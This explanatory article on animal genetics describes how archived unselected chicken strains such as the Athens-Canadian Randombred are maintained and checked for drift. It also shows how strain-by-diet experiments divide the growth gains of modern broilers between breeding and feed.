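# Comparing archived unselected strains with modern livestock to find which harms come from breeding

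## Why a harm in modern livestock needs a comparison before breeding is blamed

In animal breeding, selection means choosing which animals become parents based on a measured trait, such as weight or milk yield. Breeders have selected intensively for a century or more, and farm animals have changed a great deal. A few research stations bred some of their chickens and cattle for decades without selection, and others stored frozen semen from the sires of the time. Researchers can use these archives to raise animals with the genes of the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s alongside modern ones and find out which changes, including harmful ones, come from breeding.

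The broiler, the chicken that farmers raise for meat, shows why the comparison is worth making. A modern broiler weighs several times what its 1950s predecessor weighed at the same age. *Beyond the Chicken*, a review of birds in physiological research, describes heart disorders as typical of adult broilers and limb deformities and lameness as prevalent. In one such leg disease, tibial dyschondroplasia, a plug of cartilage in the growing leg fails to turn to bone. Selection for fast growth is the obvious possible cause. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) argue in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production* that past breeding goals across farm species centred on growth and neglected fertility, welfare and health.

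Husbandry, meaning everything people do to the animals apart from breeding them, changed in the same decades. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service credits the industry's gains to genetics and feed, but also to enclosed houses with tunnel ventilation, evaporative cooling, better lighting and automated controls. The National Chicken Council's *U.S. Chicken Industry History* also lists new pharmaceuticals among the technologies that large integrated companies were able to adopt. Any of these changes could affect a bird's legs or heart, and husbandry can have a strong effect even when breeding is held constant. The University of Florida's agricultural institute, UF/IFAS, reports dramatic differences in performance among farms of one company in one region, all using the same feed and the same genetics. Because breeding and husbandry changed together, the historical record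 alone cannot separate their effects.

### How selection changes a trait

The standard account of selection is a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. R is the response, the change in the population average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage, S, that their offspring are expected to inherit.

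The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example of selection on a trait with an average of 30 and a heritability of 0.3. The breeder picks five parents that score 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32. They average 37, an advantage of 7, so the expected response is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 and the next generation should average 32.1. The other 4.9 points of the parents' advantage came from good conditions, luck, or gene combinations that break up in reproduction. The response is smaller if the highest-scoring parents are less fertile. If the best parent leaves one offspring, the second leaves two, the third leaves three, and the last two leave five each, the parents' advantage weighted by offspring falls to 4.7 and the response to 1.41.

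Small steps like these add up quickly. If a breeder keeps the fastest-growing 5% of a flock, and growth rate follows a normal distribution, the parents average about two standard deviations above the flock mean. *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* (Hill, 2008) gives 25% as the traditional estimate for the heritability of growth rate in chickens. At that heritability, the next generation's mean is about half a standard deviation higher than the flock's.

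Heritability is the genetic share of the differences among animals living at the same time in similar conditions. It does not measure how much of a change over decades came from breeding. A heritability of 25% for growth therefore does not mean that breeding caused a quarter of the growth gained since 1957. Hill estimates that genetics account for about 80% of that gain.

### Why traits that nobody selected also move

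A correlated response is a change in a trait nobody selected for, caused by selection on another trait. The University of New England's *Genetic Correlation*, a set of lecture notes, gives two genetic reasons. The first is pleiotropy, in which one gene influences both traits. For example, a gene that adds breast muscle also adds to the load on the legs. The second is linkage, in which the genes for the two traits lie close together on one chromosome and so tend to be inherited together. Selection for one then carries the other along, which geneticists call hitchhiking. In *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) propose hitchhiking as an explanation for strong signs of selection across a block of immune genes in dairy cattle. The block lies in a region where paired chromosomes seldom exchange segments.

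The University of Washington's *Selection on Multiple Traits* notes that associations that come from linkage weaken over time, because chromosomes exchange segments and neighbouring genes are eventually separated. A harm that comes from pleiotropy does not fade in this way. Breeders can still select against it directly, though this slows progress in the trait they wanted.

For two traits the breeder's equation becomes a pair, which LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* writes in this form:

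R₁ = V₁β₁ + V₁₂β₂
R₂ = V₂β₂ + V₁₂β₁

Each β is the strength of selection on one trait with the other held constant. V₁ and V₂ measure the heritable variation in each trait, and V₁₂ measures how far the heritable parts vary together. If breeders select only on growth (trait 1), β₂ is zero and growth changes by V₁β₁, but leg strength (trait 2) still changes by V₁₂β₁. Leg strength therefore changes by V₁₂/V₁ for each unit of growth gained. With V₁ at 4 and V₁₂ at −1, leg strength would fall by one unit for every four units of growth gained.

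The same textbook describes a selection experiment on stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit on long stalks. In some lines, the experimenter bred from the ten males out of fifty with the longest stalks for their body size, and in others from the ten with the shortest. Females were chosen at random. After ten generations, the males' stalk-to-body ratio was 1.29 in the long-stalk lines and 1.14 in the short-stalk lines. The females' ratios had also diverged, to 0.90 and 0.82, even though only males had been selected for stalk length.

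A correlated response can even go in the opposite direction to direct selection. Of 634 Galápagos ground finches measured in 1976, only 15% survived to the next year. Heavy birds with deep bills were more likely to survive and, other things equal, so were birds with slightly shorter bills. Bill length still rose in the next generation, because it is genetically correlated with weight and bill depth.

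Selection for growth could therefore damage legs or hearts through a known mechanism. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* (2026) cites several studies that found a negative association between growth traits and walking ability or leg health. How much damage this mechanism did in fifty years of actual breeding is a separate question, and two obvious ways of answering it are inadequate.

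### Trends over time

One way to compare modern broilers with earlier ones is to use historical records. The National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present* (2022), a trade association table, puts US broiler mortality at 18% in 1925, 7% in 1955 and 5% in 2000. The feed conversion ratio (feed eaten divided by weight gained) fell from 3 in 1955 to 1.95 in 2000. Modern birds look hardier and more efficient on these figures.

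Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi, in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003), raised a 1957 strain and a 2001 commercial strain in one experiment, on diets typical of each period. Few birds died in either strain, but mortality in the old one was about half that in the modern one. This is compatible with the earlier fall in national mortality if better husbandry prevented more deaths than breeding caused. The age at slaughter also fell, from 70 days in 1955 to 47 in 2000, so there were fewer days in which a bird could die before slaughter. National mortality has risen again since 2013, from 3.7% to 5.9%, but blaming breeding for that rise would be as poorly supported as crediting it with the earlier fall.

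Even when test stations try to keep conditions steady over the years, it is hard to tell whether breeding caused a trend. German stations tried to do this for laying hens from 1975 to 1999. Hill reports that deaths among the hens fell until the stations stopped beak treatment, which was meant to limit pecking injuries, and then rose. In Dutch pig-testing stations, the back fat of Landrace pigs fell from 45 millimetres in 1930 to 24 in 1990. Much of the drop came before modern breeding programmes, and feeding pigs less also makes them leaner, so Hill leaves open how much of the change was genetic. A flat trend is no easier to interpret. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby have barely changed since about 1950, although an analysis of Thoroughbred pedigrees predicted substantial genetic improvement.

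### Correlations within today's herds

The other way is to estimate the genetic correlation between two traits from living relatives. If bulls whose daughters produce a lot of milk also tend to have daughters that conceive late, some of the same genes probably affect both traits. The breeder can put the estimate into the two-trait equation and calculate how selection for milk should affect fertility.

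Genetic variances measured at the start of selection predict its results reasonably well for a few generations. Over a longer span, Walsh (2016) writes, they lose essentially all predictive power, because selection changes how common each gene variant is. Correlations between traits shift for the same reason. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* recounts the geneticist Douglas Falconer's 1960 argument about how they shift when breeders select on two traits at once. Variants that improve both traits spread first. Once every animal carries them, they no longer contribute to differences between animals, leaving the variants that help one trait and hurt the other. The correlation therefore becomes more negative as selection proceeds, and a breeder who measured it at the end and projected it back over fifty years would overstate the early damage.

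In simulations, correlations between traits can change substantially under selection. In one scenario from *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* (2026), every simulated gene had a favourable effect on both milk and fertility, but the correlation between the traits still fell from about 0.65 to 0.34 in fifty generations. *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection* (2026) simulated strong selection on a production trait alone, and fitness deteriorated as its correlation with production declined.

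*Untangling the positive genetic correlation between rainbow trout growth and survival* suggests that long selection for growth may push animals towards a physiological limit and expose conflicts between growth and health that an unselected population would never show. If so, a correlation measured at the start of selection would understate the later damage. Correlations can change even within one lactation. *Genetic effects and correlations between production and fertility traits* found that the negative correlation between milk yield and fertility in Holstein cows grew stronger over the first 60 days.

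Breeders can use a more refined statistical method, best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), which combines pedigrees and performance records to estimate each animal's genetic merit and the genetic trend across years. Hill considers it excellent for comparing animals born close together but advises caution over many generations. The results depend on the heritabilities that the user supplies, and the method needs parents whose offspring span several years. Where generations turn over annually, the links between years are weak and errors accumulate. Disease can also make the trend misleading. If a pathogen keeps mutating and breeders keep selecting animals that resist its latest form, each short comparison shows progress, but the gains may add up to no lasting advantage.

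### Raising old and new animals together

Hill's remedy is to compare animals with different genetic make-up, or genotypes, in the same environment. The older genotype can come from a control strain, a population bred without deliberate selection so that it stays genetically close to its founders. In a "randombred" control strain, the parents mate at random. The modern strain consists of commercial animals from the time of the study.

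Breeders compared birds raised under the same conditions before anyone used this method to compare old strains with modern ones. According to University of Wisconsin Extension's *The Chicken of Tomorrow*, competitors in the 1940s Chicken of Tomorrow contest sent in eggs. The organisers hatched and raised all the chicks in controlled conditions on a standard diet, so a farmer gained nothing from having a better barn.

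Suppose that, compared with old animals under old husbandry, new genes alone raise the rate of lameness by *b*, new husbandry alone raises it by *h*, and the two together add a further amount *i*, the interaction. Historical records give only the total rise, *b* + *h* + *i*, and can't separate its parts. If researchers raise both strains under old husbandry, the difference in lameness between them is *b*. Under modern husbandry it is *b* + *i*. In each comparison *h* drops out because both strains are kept under the same husbandry and differ only in what they inherited.

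Interactions between breed and environment are common enough to worry about. *The Interactive Effects of Nutrient Density and Breed on Growth Performance* (2024) compared fast-growing broilers with a slower-growing breed on a richer and a poorer diet. Over six weeks, the fast-growing birds gained less weight on the poorer diet, while the slower-growing birds ate more of it and grew as well as they did on the richer one. A trial using only one of the diets would have given a misleading idea of the difference in growth between the breeds.

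Researchers can give both strains the same housing, light, temperature, vaccines and feed, but they cannot make the animals eat the same amount, and a ration designed for a modern broiler may suit an old one badly. Animals of the same age also differ greatly in size, so matching them by age rather than weight can reverse a result. Hill notes that in the 1957 and 2001 broilers, mortality was higher in the modern strain at a given age but lower at a given weight. A mother's age can also affect her young, apart from the genes she passes on. Comparing the offspring of old and new sires avoids much of this, but it captures only the additive part of the genetic change, which does not depend on particular combinations of genes.

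The control strain may also have changed genetically since it was founded. Gene frequencies change at random between generations. This is called genetic drift, and it is stronger in small populations. Geneticists measure it by the effective population size (Ne), the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. Natural selection also continues when breeders stop selecting. If it has made the old strain lighter or less productive, the comparison will overstate the effect of breeding. Hill describes this as a major source of debate.

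Hill's more basic reservation is that the genetic share of an improvement is not always worth knowing. Modern cereals outyield old ones largely because breeders shortened the straw, which lets the plants take heavy fertiliser without falling over. Genes and husbandry changed to fit each other. A breeder mostly needs to know how the stock compares with that of competitors today, but someone who wants to remove a harm is in a different position. If lameness appears only when modern genes meet modern feed, then the separate effects of breeding and husbandry (*b* and *h*) are both near zero and their interaction (*i*) is large. The lameness can't then be blamed on one rather than the other, but changing either would prevent it.

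## How unselected strains are made, kept and checked for change

Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi raised a 2001 broiler beside birds from the Athens-Canadian Randombred, a control strain at the University of Georgia. The strain descends from the Ottawa Meat Control, which Canadian government geneticists assembled in the mid-1950s. Another branch lives in Edmonton, Alberta. More than 100 published papers have used the Athens birds to represent 1950s meat chickens, so a genetic change in this stock could distort much of the evidence on what breeding did to broilers.

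### From Ottawa to Athens and Edmonton

Ed Merritt and Robb Gowe, of the Central Experimental Farm in Ottawa, started with four strains of white meat chickens. Collins (2013), in *Incubation Temperature Effects on Broiler Chicken Embryos*, traces three of them to commercial breeders. Two of these had Cornish ancestry and the third was White Wyandotte. The fourth strain, the Ottawa Broad Breasted White, was experimental. As Nudds recounts in *Celebrating Genetic Progress*, the geneticists crossed the strains in pairs, crossed the offspring of those pairs with each other, and then bred at random from the result. The strain is therefore a blend of stocks of its time and differs somewhat from any one broiler that farmers were raising.

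Gowe had come across control strains as a graduate student at Cornell, and he wanted one for selection experiments, to separate genetic gains from the effects of the environment. Jim Chambers, a later member of the Ottawa group, said the strains were also meant to keep a reserve of genes. Allan Grunder, another Ottawa geneticist, used them to study harms, linking green muscle disease, in which part of the breast muscle dies, to higher body weight.

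Poultry scientists in the southern United States wanted a control strain for the same reason. They had been collaborating on a regional breeding project since 1947, and one of its objectives was to develop "reliable control stocks". Researchers in Ottawa sent pedigreed eggs to the project's station in Athens, where 1,806 chicks hatched on 30 March 1958. The staff chose breeders from the same families that the Canadians were using, so that the two flocks would start as similar as possible. They also kept a second control strain, the Athens Randombred, which they had founded in 1956 with birds from ten commercial sources.

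The University of Alberta in Edmonton began conserving old poultry stocks in 1986, with birds from the federal research station in Ontario and from Roy Crawford, a geneticist at the University of Saskatchewan. Alberta Agriculture and Forestry's *Genetic Preservation Summit* (2017) lists the 1957 broiler line among those that came from Saskatchewan. The line came with a second Ottawa control, which Chambers had developed in 1978 from birds contributed by nine breeding companies.

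Some papers date the original strain to 1955 and others to 1957, but they mean the same stock. Collins gives 1955 as the year the strain was developed from its four parent stocks. The Alberta researchers count from 1957, when Agriculture Canada decided to preserve it, according to The Poultry Site's *Immortalising An Age Old Strain Of Poultry* (2007). Each round of crossing took a generation, so it could plausibly have taken about two years to get from the first crosses to a settled random-bred flock.

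### Breeding without choosing

The simplest way to avoid selection is to pick the next generation's parents at random. Chance then gives some parents many offspring in the breeding flock and others none, which speeds up genetic drift. Hens that lay more eggs, or whose chicks survive better, also have more chicks in the draw, so more of their chicks are likely to be picked.

A pedigreed flock avoids much of this. The keepers record the parents of every chick, and each generation they replace every sire with one of his sons and every dam with one of her daughters, so a hen that lays twice as many eggs as another still leaves one daughter. Hicks, Shaffner and colleagues (1967), in *Genetic and Physiologic Bases for Poultry Improvement*, describe two American control strains that breeders kept this way, the Cornell and the Connecticut. Each had at least 50 males and 250 females, and no bird could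 mate with a full or half sibling.

Banning sibling matings delays inbreeding, but over many generations the number of parents and how evenly they contribute offspring matter more. Artificial insemination helps even out the males' contributions, because in an open pen a few dominant males may father most of the chicks.

In 1962 the Athens-Canadian flock had at least 60 males and 300 females. By 2012 it had 108 males and 150 females. The keepers mated each rooster to several hens that were sisters to one another, but never to his own full sisters. This slows inbreeding, though it isn't strictly random mating, in which every male has the same chance of fertilising any egg. Researchers can be less careful about parentage when the eggs are for an experiment. Su, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Fatty Acid Composition and Regulatory Gene Expression in Late-Term Embryos*, inseminated Athens hens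 with pooled semen, which saves work but hides which male fathered which embryo.

### The arithmetic of drift

Even with perfectly equal families, each parent passes on a random half of its genes, and some variants disappear by chance. The effective population size, Ne, determines how quickly this happens. James (1962), in *The spread of genes in random mating control populations*, gives a formula for a pedigreed flock with M males and F females:

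1/Ne = 3/(16M) + 1/(16F)

If the keepers instead draw parents by lot, and all birds of one sex have equal chances, the formula is:

1/Ne = 1/(4M) + 1/(4F)

The first formula gives an Ne of 300 for the 60 males and 300 females of Athens in 1962, and the second gives 200. Keeping pedigrees therefore raised Ne as much as enlarging the flock by half would have.

Inbreeding is the probability that a bird's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in the founding flock. After t generations it is:

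1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

Drift also moves the strain's average for any heritable trait up or down at random. If many identical flocks started from the same founders, the variance among their averages after t generations would be about t/Ne times the additive genetic variance, which is the part of the variation that the breeder's equation treats as passed from parents to offspring. The formula somewhat overestimates the variance among flocks once inbreeding is severe.

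For a flock with an Ne of 100 and 50 generations, inbreeding is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. The drift variance is 50/100, or half the additive variance, so the typical drift is the square root of one half, about 0.7 additive standard deviations. The same calculation for actual flocks, if they kept the same numbers for 50 generations, gives these figures:

| Flock | Males and females | Ne | Inbreeding | Typical drift, in additive standard deviations |
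|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens-Canadian, 1962 | 60 and 300, pedigreed | 300 | 8% | 0.4 |
| Athens-Canadian, 2012 | 108 and 150, pedigreed | 465 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Athens Randombred, 2012 | 15 and about 55, no pedigrees | 47 | 41% | 1.0 |

The Athens-Canadian flock shrank by about a hundred birds between 1962 and 2012, but its calculated Ne rose because males had been the scarcer sex. The calculation assumes that all 108 roosters bred and contributed equally. The Edmonton flock's Ne is harder to estimate. In 2007 its keepers took 400 eggs a year from 300 birds. If the birds mated at random, 50 males and 250 females would give an Ne of 167, and 20 males and 280 females would give 75. The flock's Ottawa ancestors had also bred without pedigrees from 1974, so the example with an Ne of 100 may be about right for this branch.

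One generation at an effective population size (Ne) of 20 produces as much genetic drift as 15 generations at 300, so a single disease outbreak, or moving only a few birds to another station, can affect drift more than the flock's usual size does.

Suppose weights at six weeks have a standard deviation of 90 grams and a heritability of 25%. The additive standard deviation is then 45 grams, and typical drift over 50 generations is about 18 grams at an Ne of 300 and 32 grams at 100. The modern broilers of 2001 outweighed the Athens birds by more than two kilograms at that age, so drift can't account for the gap in growth. Drift could matter much more for traits in which old and modern birds differ only slightly, including some of the health traits.

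Measuring more birds doesn't correct for drift. James compares the error from drift with the error from measuring a limited number of birds. On the assumptions above, with 180 birds measured and an Ne of 300, one generation of drift adds only 0.15 times as much variance as the sampling of birds does, but 50 generations add 7.5 times as much. A large experiment can therefore give a very precise average for a flock that has drifted away from its founders.

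James also tested the theory on a control flock of Australorp chickens at the University of Queensland. The flock had 10 to 12 males and 60 to 84 females a year, which gave an actual Ne of between 35 and 39. Inbreeding rose by 1.27% a generation, close to the 1.37% he expected.

### Selection that nobody intended

Unlike drift, natural selection changes a strain in a particular direction. In the Queensland flock, family sizes varied more than chance would produce, which James took as a sign of natural selection. In 1957 the chicks' feed lacked riboflavin, a vitamin, and many died. Family sizes became more uneven that year, which suggests that some families withstood the deficiency better than others. A flock can adapt in this way to its keepers' mistakes, as well as to the station's cages, feed and diseases.

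Equal family contributions stop most selection between families but not within them. If two brothers hatch and the weaker dies, the stronger replaces the sire. Inbreeding tends to lower fertility, survival and growth. An old strain that had become frail through inbreeding would make modern birds look healthier by comparison.

A strain may also change when it is first founded. *Effectiveness of Selection in Poultry* reports that when researchers stopped selecting in three commercial crosses of chickens, egg numbers fell by 11% to 15%, then fell no further in a second generation without selection. Egg weight, body weight and adult mortality did not change significantly. Egg numbers may have fallen because crossbred birds lose part of their hybrid vigour when they breed among themselves. A new control strain may therefore lay fewer eggs than the commercial birds it came from, even if it never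 changes again, while its body weight remains a fair baseline.

### Comparing the strain with its own past

A strain can be checked for change by comparing the birds' weights with those recorded for their ancestors. University of Alberta researchers did this when they raised their 1957 and 1978 strains beside a 2005 broiler. At 42 days the 1957 birds averaged 586 grams, about 45 grams (7%) less than Merritt and Gowe had recorded in 1959. The 1978 birds averaged 1,205 grams, 10% less than the 1,336 grams in the parent strain's early records.

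Drift could produce a loss of 45 grams, particularly if Ne was nearer 100 than 300, but a shared cause seems more likely. Both strains were lighter, and drift is as likely to make a strain heavier as lighter. Possible shared causes are natural selection, inbreeding and the ration, which followed recommendations for the modern broiler. The 1957 birds wasted a lot of feed in the early weeks, when it came as crumbs, and did better after a change to pellets.

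The records can't settle whether the strain changed genetically, because the ancestors lived in a different barn and ate different feed, and better husbandry since 1959 could have hidden part of a genetic decline. Even so, an error of 45 grams is small compared with the weight difference between the old and modern strains. It would inflate the estimated ratio of modern to old body weight by about 8%.

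Mature weight seems to have held steady. The Alberta researchers estimated 2,373 grams for the 1957 strain, and the 1959 record lists 2,383 grams for birds at 147 days. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers stopped weighing at 56 days, when the birds averaged 905 grams, and calculated the mature weight by extending a growth curve.

The Athens birds have been steadier. On a 1957-style diet, they weighed 508 grams at six weeks in a 1991 experiment and 539 grams in 2001. At twelve weeks, they weighed 1,400 and 1,430 grams. Both experiments took place at the same research centre and used a similar diet, which removes some of the differences that make comparisons with old records unreliable, but the decade between them is a short part of the strain's history.

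### Comparing one flock with another

Henry Marks and Paul Siegel followed the Athens-Canadian strain from 1958 to 1968, raising samples in both Georgia and Virginia. Most production traits showed no significant trend. The exceptions differed between the two places and included adult weight, egg production and egg weight. Marks also compared the Athens birds with the Ottawa parent flock from 1959 to 1965 and found most traits similar.

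In the Athens flock, adult weight had fallen and egg production had risen, but the same changes occurred in the Athens Randombred, a separate strain at the same station. Marks concluded that the environment was responsible, which is reasonable because two strains are unlikely to drift in the same direction on several traits. Natural selection could also explain the shared trend, though, because the station's conditions could favour the same kinds of birds in both flocks. The first flock's similarity to the Ottawa flock is better evidence against purely local adaptation.

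One trait, comb type, did change genetically. Rose combs became more common in the Athens flock, and the Athens and Ottawa flocks came to differ in how often birds had rose and pea combs. Marks thought combs were a poor guide to the rest of the genome, because the genes behind them affect fitness and don't follow the usual ratios of inheritance. That is a fair reason not to infer a change in growth, but the change in combs still shows that using pedigrees and keeping several hundred birds did not hold every gene frequency constant.

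New feather colours don't necessarily show that a strain has changed genetically. The Edmonton flock came from white strains and now has some coloured birds, but random mating can bring two hidden recessive variants together in one chick even if neither has become more common. In the Athens flock, descriptions from the early 1960s already mention red and black in the plumage.

Powell and Bowman (1971), in *Genetic control populations*, argued that studying a single control strain is a poor way to test whether control strains work. They kept six, each with a planned 50 males and 150 females, and compared them over eight generations. They found no obvious regular change in sexual maturity, body weight or egg production. The planned numbers give an Ne of about 240, at which typical drift over eight generations would be less than a fifth of an additive standard deviation, so the result is weak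 evidence of what might happen over fifty. They also had trouble maintaining the number of birds, especially in the Wyandotte strain, because males produced little semen and hens laid few eggs.

Duplicate flocks of one strain make drift easier to detect, because they tend to diverge if they drift independently. The Cornell strain had a second flock in Lafayette, Indiana, partly for this purpose and partly in case the first was lost. The Athens and Edmonton flocks were not planned as a pair, but they can be compared in the same way. Their weights at 56 days agreed after nearly half a century of separate breeding, which makes a large drift in either flock's growth unlikely. Two flocks can still change in the same way if captivity favours the same genes in both.

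Frozen tissue could expose such a shared change, because its genes stop changing once it is frozen. Stored semen serves this purpose in pigs and cattle, but bird semen lacks the chromosome that makes a chick female, which passes only from mother to daughter. Canada's animal genetics programme has therefore tried freezing the ovaries and testes of newly hatched chicks and transplanting them into other chicks. The 2017 summit proceedings report that of 22 recipients in 2015, only one male grew the graft to maturity.

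### Who pays for an unselected flock

Until freezing works better, keepers have to feed a control strain every day and breed from it regularly, even when no one needs it for an experiment. The Connecticut strain was gone by 1967. Budget cuts in 1998 forced the University of Georgia to shrink both Athens strains and move them to its poultry research centre. Collins, Marks and colleagues (2016) suggest in *History of the Athens Canadian Random Bred and the Athens Random Bred* that the Athens-Canadian may be the oldest surviving pedigreed control strain of commercial meat chickens.

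Crawford described the loss of poultry stocks in Canada as extreme and argued in a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that a public agency would have to preserve them. He later said he was disappointed that Agriculture Canada had failed to do so. Universities took over part of the job, and one asked the public for money.

Keeping the heritage flocks in Edmonton cost $65,000 a year, more than the poultry centre felt it could afford. In 2013 it began letting people adopt a hen. For $150, a supporter could name a bird and receive a dozen eggs every two weeks. More than 500 people had joined for 2017, and another 400 were waiting. At one hen each, 500 supporters bring in $75,000, enough to cover the earlier upkeep cost if the scheme costs little to run. The centre also sells older hens for stewing, and farm shops sell chicks of several of its lines, including the 1978 broiler.

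The university keeps some other old lines as duplicates of flocks in Guelph, Ontario, so that either centre could rebuild the lines after a fire or disease outbreak. Donald Shaver, a commercial breeder, donated these lines after his former company no longer had a market for them.

Nick Anthony, a poultry geneticist at the University of Arkansas, told the same summit that university lines disappear when the work matters only to the person doing it or when nobody can justify the cost. He has still founded new control strains, one from the broilers of 1995 and another in 2015. The 2015 strain includes birds prone to woody breast, a hardening of the breast muscle, and white striping, in which lines of fat run through that muscle. If the strain survives, later researchers can raise it alongside the broilers of their time and measure whether breeders have reduced these defects.

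## How a strain-by-diet experiment divides the gain in growth

Raising an old strain beside a modern one on the same feed measures the effect of breeding only for birds eating that feed. It can't show how much improved feed added to growth, or whether modern birds benefit from it more than birds of the old strain do. To find out, researchers use a factorial experiment, which includes every combination of the causes they are studying, so two strains and two diets make four combinations.

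Havenstein, Ferket and colleagues (1994), in *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 vs 1991 broilers*, compared the Athens-Canadian Randombred, which represented the broilers of 1957, with an Arbor Acres broiler of 1991. They fed some birds of each strain a diet typical of 1957 and the others a diet typical of 1991, and they penned males and females separately, which made eight groups. The 32 pens were in four blocks, each with one pen of every group, so that differences between parts of the building would affect all the groups about equally. The researchers weighed the birds and their feed at 21, 42, 56, 70 and 84 days, which covers the ages at which farmers would have sold either strain.

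Ten years later, *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* repeated the comparison with the Ross 308 broiler and the feed of 2001. Sherwood had already used the same method in a 1977 study, which Mussini (2012) describes in *Comparative Response of Different Broiler Genotypes to Dietary Nutrient Levels*. Sherwood raised the Athens strain and a 1976 line on feeds of 1953 and 1976. Growth rate had risen by 225%, and by Sherwood's figures, genes accounted for 90% of the rise.

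### What "feed" included

In the 1991 and 2001 experiments, the old and new feeds differed in many ways. The researchers matched energy, protein, vitamins, minerals and coccidiostats (drugs against a gut parasite) to the practice of each period. They served the 1957 feed as mash, a loose ground meal, and the newer feeds as crumbles for chicks and pellets for older birds. According to Mussini, the 2001 feed contained more energy, protein and amino acids such as lysine than the 1957 feed, and birds may have eaten less of the 1957 feed because it was mash rather than pellets. Any effect attributed to feed could therefore come from the recipe, the drugs or the pelleting.

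All the birds, even those on 1957 feed, lived in a modern research building, and the researchers did not vary housing, lighting or stocking density. The experiments divide the gain in growth between genes and feed, and leave out the other changes farmers made. If modern birds need modern ventilation to reach their full weight, the gain that depends on ventilation counts as genetic, because every bird had it. If better housing helps every bird equally, the experiments do not detect its effect.

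An older record gives a rough check on how housing affected growth. The birds that Merritt and Gowe weighed in Ottawa in 1959 averaged about 630 grams at 42 days, at least as much as their descendants weighed on either feed in either experiment. The comparison shows no sign that a newer building made this strain grow faster, although the Ottawa feed was also different.

### The four weights

Here *b* is the weight that new genes alone add, *h* the weight that new feed alone adds, and *i* their interaction. If W is the average weight, with the strain given first and the feed second, then:

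b = W(modern, old) − W(old, old)
h = W(old, modern) − W(old, old)
i = W(modern, modern) − W(modern, old) − W(old, modern) + W(old, old)

The three add up to the total gain, W(modern, modern) − W(old, old).

In the 2001 experiment, the old strain weighed 539 grams at 42 days on old feed and 578 grams on new feed. The modern strain weighed 2,126 and 2,672 grams. This gives:

b = 2,126 − 539 = 1,587 grams
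h = 578 − 539 = 39 grams
i = 2,672 − 2,126 − 578 + 539 = 507 grams

Of the total gain of 2,133 grams, new genes alone account for 74%, new feed alone for 2% and the interaction for 24%.

New feed added 546 grams to a modern bird but only 39 grams to an old one. The difference, 507 grams, is the interaction between genes and feed. It is also the difference between what new genes added on new feed (2,094 grams) and on old feed (1,587 grams). The four weights provide no basis for attributing it to genes or to feed.

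If breeders had changed the birds first and nutritionists had then changed the feed, breeding would account for 1,587 grams of the gain, or 74%, and feed for the remaining 546 grams. If the feed had changed first, it would account for 39 grams and breeding for 2,094 grams, or 98%. Both changed gradually over the same decades, so averaging the two results is a reasonable compromise, and it attributes 86% of the gain to breeding.

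Another option is to divide the ratio of the weights instead of the difference. Modern birds on modern feed weighed 4.96 times as much as old birds on old feed. That ratio is the product of 3.94 for genes on old feed, 1.07 for feed given to old birds, and 1.17 for the interaction. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which can be divided in the same way as the difference in grams. The genetic share is then 86% on old feed and 96% on new feed, averaging 91%.

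Breeding often gets the credit for 85 to 90% of the growth of modern broilers. These weights support that figure only if the interaction is split about equally between genes and feed. Other splits give different figures from the same experiments. Mussini attributes over 90% of the difference between males at 56 days to genes in the 1991 experiment, and over 95% in the 2001 one. Those shares are close to the genetic shares at 42 days when the whole interaction is counted as genetic. Monteiro, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Updated nutritional program improves performance, carcass yield, and profitability*, write that genes raised weight by a factor of 3.5 and credit nutrition with 20%. Those numbers fit the 1991 experiment if the effect of genes is counted first and the whole interaction is assigned to feed: 508 grams × 3.5 × 1.2 is about 2,130 grams, the weight of the modern birds on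 modern feed.

The convention makes little difference to the broad conclusion, since breeding accounts for about three quarters of the gain even when the whole interaction is counted as feed's share. It matters more for predicting what happens when only one cause changes. Putting the 2001 birds back on 1957 feed would reduce growth by 546 grams a bird, while giving the 1957 birds the 2001 feed would add 39 grams. The average feed share of 14%, about 290 grams, is wrong in both cases. The convention also matters more for traits in which the interaction is a larger part of the total, such as leg disease in the 1991 birds.

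### The 1991 weights and feed conversion

In the 1991 experiment, old birds on old feed weighed 508 grams at 42 days and modern birds on modern feed weighed 2,132. The new feed raised the modern birds' weight by 20% at that age, so on old feed they must have weighed about 1,777 grams. It raised the old birds' weight by 22%, though that figure isn't specific to 42 days. If it applies at that age, the old birds weighed about 620 grams on new feed.

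| | Weight, 1991 experiment | Weight, 2001 experiment | Feed conversion ratio, 2001 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old strain, old feed | 508 g | 539 g | 2.34 |
| Old strain, new feed | about 620 g | 578 g | 2.14 |
| Modern strain, old feed | about 1,777 g | 2,126 g | 1.92 |
| Modern strain, new feed | 2,132 g | 2,672 g | 1.62 |
| Genetic share, measured on old feed | 78% | 74% | 58% |
| Genetic share, measured on new feed | 93% | 98% | 72% |
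| Average of the two shares | 86% | 86% | 65% |

The average genetic share of the weight gain is the same in both experiments, but the interactions differ. In 1991, the new feed raised the weight of both strains by about a fifth. That is more grams for the heavier strain, so an interaction appears in grams but almost vanishes on a logarithmic scale. In 2001, the new feed raised the old strain's weight by 7% and the modern strain's by 26%. That interaction remains on either scale, so it is better evidence that modern birds had come to respond more strongly to modern feed.

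The division also depends on the birds' age. By 84 days, the new feed was adding only 8% to the weight of the 1991 broilers, and its share of the total gain had fallen to 11%, from 22% at 42 days. Havenstein and colleagues thought the feed's advantage shrank because more of the birds had leg problems.

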